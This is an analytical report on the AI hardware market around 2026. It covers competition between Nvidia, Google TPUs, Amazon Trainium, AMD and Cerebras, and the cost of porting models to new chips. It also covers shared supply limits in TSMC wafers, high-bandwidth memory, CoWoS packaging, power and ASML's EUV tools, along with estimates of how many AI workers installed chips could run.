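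Meta has started serving AI models in production on TPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to use six gigawatts of AMD's GPUs over several years, starting with one gigawatt in the second half of 2026. Meta announced an agreement of similar size with AMD in February 2026. AMD gave each company the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares at almost no cost as certain targets are met. The shares work like a discount, so the deals are not evidence that AMD's chips would be competitive at full price.

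OpenAI also agreed in January 2026 to buy up to 750 megawatts of computing from Cerebras through 2028, an eighth of its AMD order. It uses Cerebras to answer some requests much faster than GPUs can. Customers already pay several times the normal price for fast modes, but GPUs are catching up. In a SemiAnalysis test, TileRT, a program that keeps one continuous process running on the GPU instead of starting thousands of small ones, reached 340 tokens a second on eight B200s. The best earlier result on any Nvidia system was 181.

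TileRT can serve only one request at a time on each server, so it is expensive to run. But an operator can switch the same GPUs back to ordinary work when demand for speed falls, while a company that buys too many Cerebras systems can't use them as flexibly. Cerebras is still faster for some models, and its agreement with OpenAI shows that a large buyer thinks the extra speed is worth paying for.

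### What it takes to move a model

Most developers write their models in PyTorch, a free programming framework that Meta created. On Nvidia's chips, PyTorch relies on CUDA programs that many outside developers have improved over the years. To run a model well on another company's chips, engineers usually have to:

1. translate the model's operations into a form that the new chip can run
2. write or tune kernels, the small programs that do the heaviest calculations
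3. divide the model among the chips in a way that suits their network
4. adapt the serving software, which forms batches and stores contexts
5. check that the answers are still as good, because chips can round numbers differently

Until recently, the popular serving programs vLLM and SGLang could run PyTorch models on TPUs only through JAX, Google's own framework. Google and Meta removed that step with TorchTPU, which they released as open source on 20 October 2026 (Simpson, *Introducing TorchTPU*, 2026). Engineers can now reuse most of the model code and the serving software, but the kernels are still specific to TPUs, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary*. Google says some models may need design changes or custom kernels to perform best (EconoTimes, *Google Open-Sources TorchTPU to Expand PyTorch Access to Its AI Chips*, 2026).

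Amazon opened a public test of TorchNeuron, its equivalent for Trainium, at about the same time. Chen and Patel used it for several weeks and liked it, but found a few bugs and judged it "nowhere close to the maturity of the CUDA ecosystem". They also wrote that Amazon's engineers were using coding agents to improve it quickly.

Getting a model to run on a new chip has thus become much easier, but getting the best performance still takes specialists. They must redo some of this work whenever a developer changes the model's design, so switching brings a yearly cost as well as the one-off cost of rewriting software. If a company spends $10 million a year on computing and TPUs would save it 30 per cent, four engineers at $500,000 a year each would use up two-thirds of the saving.

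Most companies that use AI never have to decide whether to switch chips, because they buy tokens instead of running models. If a host moves GLM-5.3 to TPUs, all its customers can use the cheaper chips without changing their own software. The cost of switching therefore limits how quickly hosts and developers can change suppliers, but small businesses can still benefit.

### Who keeps the savings

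A cheaper chip first benefits its owner. Amazon's cloud business had an operating margin of about 39 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, based on sales of $46.0 billion and operating profit of $17.8 billion (Chen (2026), *Amazon 3Q26 earnings call*). If Amazon rented out Trainium3 at that margin, an hour that costs Amazon $1.05 would cost the customer about $1.71. At the speeds in the preview, the customer would then pay 18 to 28 per cent less per token than a company that owned GB300s, while Amazon's own cost would be 49 to 56 per cent lower. If Amazon charged $2.39 an hour, the customer would save nothing even at the most favourable speed.

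Amazon said on its October earnings call that customers using its Trainium and Graviton chips had saved more than $2 billion in the quarter. But Graviton is an ordinary central processor, so only part of this saving concerns AI, and the amount depends on what Amazon assumes customers would otherwise have paid. Even if the figure is accurate, it is only a little over 4 per cent of the cloud business's sales.

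The cloud business's sales grew by 39 per cent in a year and its operating profit by 55 per cent, so its margin rose from about 35 to 39 per cent. Cheaper chips may have contributed, although Amazon's share of Anthropic's sales and many other things also affect that margin. Amazon has little reason to pass its savings on to customers if, as Jassy said, they take new AI capacity almost as soon as it is installed.

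The evidence for TPUs is better, because Shan and colleagues compared costs for outside customers. A company that can get enough TPUs and runs a suitable model should already be able to save money. Anthropic has probably negotiated even better terms because its contracts are so large. But neither result shows that developers charge less per token when their chips are cheaper. If Anthropic charges the same price for Claude whichever chip runs it, the savings from a cheaper chip raise its profit or fund more training before they help customers.

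For now, chip owners and their largest customers seem to keep most of the savings. Open-weight models would provide the clearest sign of a change, because hosts compete on price to serve the same model. If hosts using TPUs or Trainium sold GLM-5.3 for 30 per cent less than hosts using Blackwell, at the same speed and quality, for several months without making a loss, the savings would be reaching the hosts' customers. Falling rental prices for Blackwell chips would be another sign, since even companies that stay with Nvidia would then benefit from the competition. Long waiting lists for TPUs at prices close to Nvidia's would suggest that chip owners were still keeping the savings.

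## Supply limits that all chip designers share

Cheaper chips from Google or Amazon can help only as many customers as supply allows, and neither company manufactures its own. Like Nvidia and AMD, they rely on TSMC, which has about 90 per cent of the world's capacity for making the most advanced chips, and on high-bandwidth memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. If a cloud company replaces an order for Nvidia's chips with one for Google's TPUs, the same factories have to fill it, so the world may get no more computing than before.

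All the designers are short of chips at the same time. When TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona factory on 4 December 2026, its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told customers that he had no more wafers to share, according to TechSpot's *TSMC's CEO jokes that chip shortage is the fault of ASML* (2026). Executives from Apple, AMD, Broadcom, Qualcomm and Amazon attended, as did a team from Nvidia, according to ETTV America's *台積電鳳凰城P5動土* (2026). An industry analyst cited by Epoch AI claims that a lack of TPUs forced Google to buy large quantities of chips from Nvidia, a competitor.

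### How four designers divide the supply

Epoch AI estimates how much of the world's supply of three inputs each designer used in 2025:

| Input | Nvidia | Google | AMD | Amazon | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | 69% | 8% | 7% | 6% | 90% |
| Advanced packaging | 59% | 13% | 9% | 7% | 87% |
| Advanced wafers | 7% | – | – | – | 10% |

Amazon's share of packaging is the remainder after subtracting the others' shares. Google, AMD and Amazon together used about 3 per cent of advanced wafers, meaning those made with 3- and 5-nanometre processes. Epoch AI has also published slightly higher totals, more than 90 per cent for packaging and about 12 per cent for wafers. These totals use different assumptions, such as a longer gap between making a wafer and selling the finished chip.

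Nvidia's share of memory rose from 46 per cent in 2024 to 69 per cent in 2025, while the other three designers' combined share stayed around 20 per cent. Most of Nvidia's gain therefore came from buyers outside this group, especially Chinese companies that US export controls had cut off.

The scarcest input determines how many chips the industry can finish. Suppose there are enough wafers for 12 million accelerators, enough packaging for 11 million and enough memory for 10 million. The industry can then make only 10 million. A new packaging plant would not raise that number, and neither would a new chip designer, unless its chips needed less memory.

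### Chip fabrication

AI chip designers could get more wafers fairly easily in 2024 and 2025 because they used so few. They could outbid makers of phones and laptops without waiting for a new factory. Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometre wafers in 2025 than all four AI chip designers combined.

That became harder in 2026, when Nvidia moved to the 3-nanometre process with its Rubin chips. By September, TSMC was short of 3-nanometre, 2-nanometre and packaging capacity, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026). Nvidia and Apple still took most of that capacity, but Amazon had won a larger share of the 3-nanometre supply, which left less for other companies because the process was full.

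Joking with guests from companies that make chipmaking machines, including ASML, Applied Materials and Lam Research, Wei blamed them for the shortage because "they did not give us enough tools". ASML's forecasts support his point. The company can make at least 80 of its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits, in 2027 and has nearly sold out for that year. It aims to make 30 per cent more, about 104, in 2028. KSL's *ASML examining ways it can make more than 110 EUV tools* reports that the company is looking for ways to exceed 110. ASML still expects demand to exceed its planned capacity in both years, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026).

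TSMC also underestimated how much equipment it would need. Its estimates nearly doubled within two quarters, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's 20-Fab Expansion Fails to Meet AI Demand* (2026). The toolmakers bear little blame for not delivering machines that nobody had yet ordered.

Epoch AI estimates that upgrading an existing chip factory takes about two years, including 12 to 18 months to get the machines, and that building a new one takes four to five years. TSMC's second Arizona factory should start making 3-nanometre chips in volume in the second half of 2027. The fifth has no public production date, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

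### High-bandwidth memory

AI chips need more memory with each generation. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes and its B300 has 288. The four designers used about two-thirds of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2024 and 97 per cent in the last quarter of 2025. Memory's share of their chips' production cost rose from 52 to 63 per cent over those two years, according to Epoch AI.

All three memory makers had effectively sold out by May 2026, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) forecast that the shortage would last through 2027. Customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and for the EUV machines to equip them, which suggests they could not get the memory elsewhere.

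High-bandwidth memory consists of stacks of DRAM, the memory also used in computers and phones. Memory makers can therefore convert some existing production to it, which is quicker than building a plant but leaves less memory for other devices. A new production line needs many of the same machines as a chip factory, so it probably also takes about two years in an existing building and longer in a new one.

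### Packaging

Most leading AI chips use a TSMC packaging method called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). It places the processor and its memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon, whose dense wiring carries data between them. Ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them.

Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four designers used 98 to 99 per cent of TSMC's packaging capacity. TSMC then expanded quickly, and their share fell to about 85 per cent. Capacity reached 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025. *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026) puts it at about 130,000 at the end of 2026 and 260,000 by 2028, while Epoch AI puts it at 90,000 to 110,000 at the end of 2026.

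Demand has caught up with packaging capacity again. In July, Wei called capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* reports that TSMC has considered raising its packaging prices by 20 per cent and that new packaging equipment takes up to eight months to arrive. The price increase would matter little to customers, because packaging is about 15 per cent of the cost of making an AI chip, so the total would rise by only 3 per cent. A lack of capacity is much more serious, because a processor can't be used until it is packaged.

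### Power and data centres

The world's AI chips already needed more than 10 gigawatts at the start of 2026, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). A data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its AI chips, because servers, networking and cooling also use electricity.

A large data centre typically takes one to two years to build and a large power plant two to three. These times vary a lot. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while Meta's much larger Hyperion project will probably take four to five years. Installing the chips then adds from a few weeks to about three months at CoreWeave.

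Power shortages delay some projects. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that the company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked finished buildings close to a power supply. *TSMC says AI demand is straining entire supply chain, not just chipmakers* (Chen, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Wei named power as a bottleneck, along with chip capacity and equipment.

Still, the largest developers seem to be finding power. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Anthropic had about 1.4. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites forecasts that each would have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Many companies can build data centres and power plants in many places, but only one makes EUV machines.

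### Which limit matters most now

At the end of 2026, advanced wafers are probably the tightest limit, followed closely by memory. The most recent evidence is Wei's statement that TSMC has no advanced wafers to spare, and ASML's forecasts explain why the shortage will not end soon.

Epoch AI took a different view in May, describing memory as the current bottleneck and wafers as the next one. Both views may have been right when published, because Rubin production has grown since May. EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026) adds that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, is also short of optical components and circuit boards. The bottleneck can therefore differ between companies, since a chip designer with plenty of wafers may still lack memory and a cloud company may have more chips than its buildings can hold.

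Wafers, memory and packaging have all been in short supply in 2026, so relieving one shortage would probably increase output only a little before another limited it. If only one input were scarce, unused stocks of the others would build up, as some packaging stock did in mid-2025 when memory became scarce.

### Rental prices, usage limits and early orders

The hourly price of renting an existing GPU normally falls as better chips arrive. In early 2026 it rose instead, and by May it was up about 30 per cent. Epoch AI thinks rapid growth at OpenAI and Anthropic is the most likely cause.

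Anthropic's deal for xAI's Colossus 1 shows how much a large buyer will pay to get chips quickly. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for computing equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, plus part of a second data centre. If the full amount went to Colossus 1, each H100-equivalent would cost about $5.70 an hour, more than twice the $2.50 that was an optimistic rental price in 2023. The true price is lower because the deal also covers part of the second data centre, but Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic is still paying well above the usual rate. Anthropic's $5.0 billion bill for short-term computing in the third quarter suggests that capacity remained scarce after the spring.

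Developers ration their products too. In March 2025, OpenAI temporarily limited image generation after demand exceeded its chips' capacity, and in August 2025 Anthropic added weekly limits to its Claude subscriptions. A developer that charges a flat monthly fee cannot charge more at busy times, so it has to restrict use. These limits are weaker evidence of a shortage than rental prices, because they also protect a developer from subscribers who cost more than they pay.

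Companies further up the supply chain are ordering years ahead. Chipmakers are already trying to reserve ASML machines for 2029 and 2030, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML struggling to keep up with demand for chipmaking equipment*. Like Nvidia's large commitments to its suppliers, these orders encourage suppliers to expand but leave less supply for smaller competitors.

### How many AI workers the world's chips could run

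The number of AI workers that can run at once is

installed chips × share used for inference × workers per chip

Epoch AI measures installed computing in H100-equivalents, based on how much 8-bit arithmetic a chip can do. Its *AI Chip Owners* counts a seventh-generation TPU as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. Suppliers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. Epoch AI expected installed computing to roughly triple in 2026, which would bring the 16 million to about 48 million.

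Suppose half of this computing runs AI workers. The number of workers per chip is far less certain. Running one copy of a leading model takes about 30 H100s, so each chip supports about 0.03 workers if a copy runs only one worker, and about 1.7 if it runs 50. In Erdil's example of a smaller model, eight H100s handled 127 requests at once, or about 16 per chip.

| Arrangement | Workers per chip | End of 2025 | End of 2026 |
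|---|---|---|---|
| Leading model, one worker per copy | 0.03 | 270,000 | 800,000 |
| Leading model, 50 workers per copy | 1.7 | 13 million | 40 million |
| Smaller model, 127 workers on eight chips | 16 | 130 million | 380 million |

Forty million AI workers would equal about 1 per cent of the 3.6 billion people who have jobs, but running day and night all year, they would work 350 billion hours. That is about a third of the trillion hours for which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave industry a 46 per cent chance of supplying enough chips and power by 2043.

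The middle row is the most realistic, although 40 million is probably too high. The model in the bottom row could not do many of the jobs that a leading model can. Agents with long histories take up much more memory, so only about 1.25 fit on each chip in the earlier example of Mistral Large 2. Assuming that half of the chips run AI workers is also generous, because many chips select advertisements, recommend videos or train models.

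The calculation counts workers but does not measure their ability or speed. An agent that writes 69 tokens a second produces about 50 words a second, far more than any person can type, though it may have to discard much of what it writes. If each worker needed as much computing as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate for a human brain, the chips in use at the end of 2026 could run at most about 240 such workers.

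### Whether hardware growth must slow

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argues that AI companies cannot keep expanding their computing power at the recent rate. These companies have each been increasing their spending on hardware three- to fourfold a year, while the world's chip production has grown much more slowly. They have done this by taking a larger share of production, which they can't keep doing once AI uses nearly all of it.

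According to Epoch AI, world production of advanced wafers grew by about 53 per cent between 2024 and 2025, while the four designers' use of them grew about 2.2-fold, from roughly 180,000 to 380,000. Their share of production rose from 7 to 10 per cent, and if it kept growing by the same proportion each year, it would reach 100 per cent around 2032. Greenblatt expected AI to reach the limit by 2027 if trends continued, because he started from a higher share, about a fifth of TSMC's output, and assumed faster growth. AI has already reached the limit of memory supply.

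New AI computing grew 2.7-fold in 2025. Since the designers used 2.2 times as many wafers, each wafer must have provided about 1.25 times as much computing. If AI already used every advanced wafer, and wafer production grew by 30 to 50 per cent a year, the same improvement per wafer would make new computing grow 1.6- to 1.9-fold a year, which is still rapid but much slower than in 2025.

The leading developers can also grow by taking computing from other users of AI chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. If they started at 20 per cent and their computing grew a third faster than the total, their share would reach 40 per cent in two and a half years and 80 per cent in five. After that, they could grow fourfold a year only if the whole industry's investment more than doubled every year, which Epoch AI thinks is possible only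 if AI has begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

The main reply is that high prices will lead suppliers to expand. Some expansion has already begun. TSMC is ordering far more equipment, ASML is raising its output, and customers are offering to pay for memory lines. Part of the current shortage also reflects manufacturers' earlier caution, so supply may grow faster for a few years as they make up for it. But a company that responds to high prices in 2026 will get chips from an upgraded factory around the end of 2028, and from a new factory around 2031.

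AI could also help engineers expand supply. Between 50 and 85 per cent of the chips on an advanced wafer typically work. If AI helped TSMC eliminate every defect, output would rise by 18 per cent for a chip with an 85 per cent yield and double for one with a 50 per cent yield. That gain could happen only once, whereas better chip designs could keep raising the amount of computing per wafer. Speeding up the construction of factories and machines would be harder because much of that work is physical, and it may have to wait for better robots.

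Greenblatt's argument is therefore strong for the next few years and weaker over a decade. Customer spending will largely determine how long the slowdown lasts. Greenblatt thinks expanding chip factories tenfold would require AI to produce well over $1 trillion of economic value a year, and customers currently spend about $200 billion a year on generative AI. Progress would continue even if hardware growth slowed, because the number of installed chips would keep rising and better software would let each chip do more.

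### Where new suppliers would add capacity

A new chip designer can increase the world's computing capacity without a new factory if its chips do more with the same scarce inputs. If a design produces 30 per cent more tokens from the same wafers and memory, moving production to it has the same effect as building 30 per cent more capacity. Cerebras's wafer-sized chips need no high-bandwidth memory, though they still use TSMC's wafers. Without such designs, extra capacity has to come from suppliers further up the chain.

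Packaging is the easiest stage for competitors to enter because it does not need EUV machines. Intel has its own method, EMIB, and outside packaging companies such as Amkor are expanding. Live in the Future, a technology website, reports that Google, Amazon, SK Hynix and MediaTek are testing Intel's method. Once enough packaging is available, adding more will not help without more wafers and memory.

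Samsung and Intel are the main alternatives to TSMC for fabrication. *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) reports that the shortage is already pushing some orders to other foundries. If Samsung or Intel has suitable machines that are partly idle, new orders can raise world output almost immediately. But both also buy their EUV machines from ASML. When ASML has sold out, a machine that goes to Intel is one that TSMC does not get, so chip buyers gain another supplier without any increase in world capacity. Output could even fall if Intel got fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC.

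More EUV machines must therefore come from ASML and its suppliers, at least for several years. The quickest way to increase memory supply would be for the three existing makers to build new lines or convert old ones. China's CXMT is trying to become a fourth, but US export controls limit the machines it can buy, and Chinese designers such as Huawei would probably take most of its output. CXMT's memory could still increase the world's supply of AI chips, though Western developers would get few of them.
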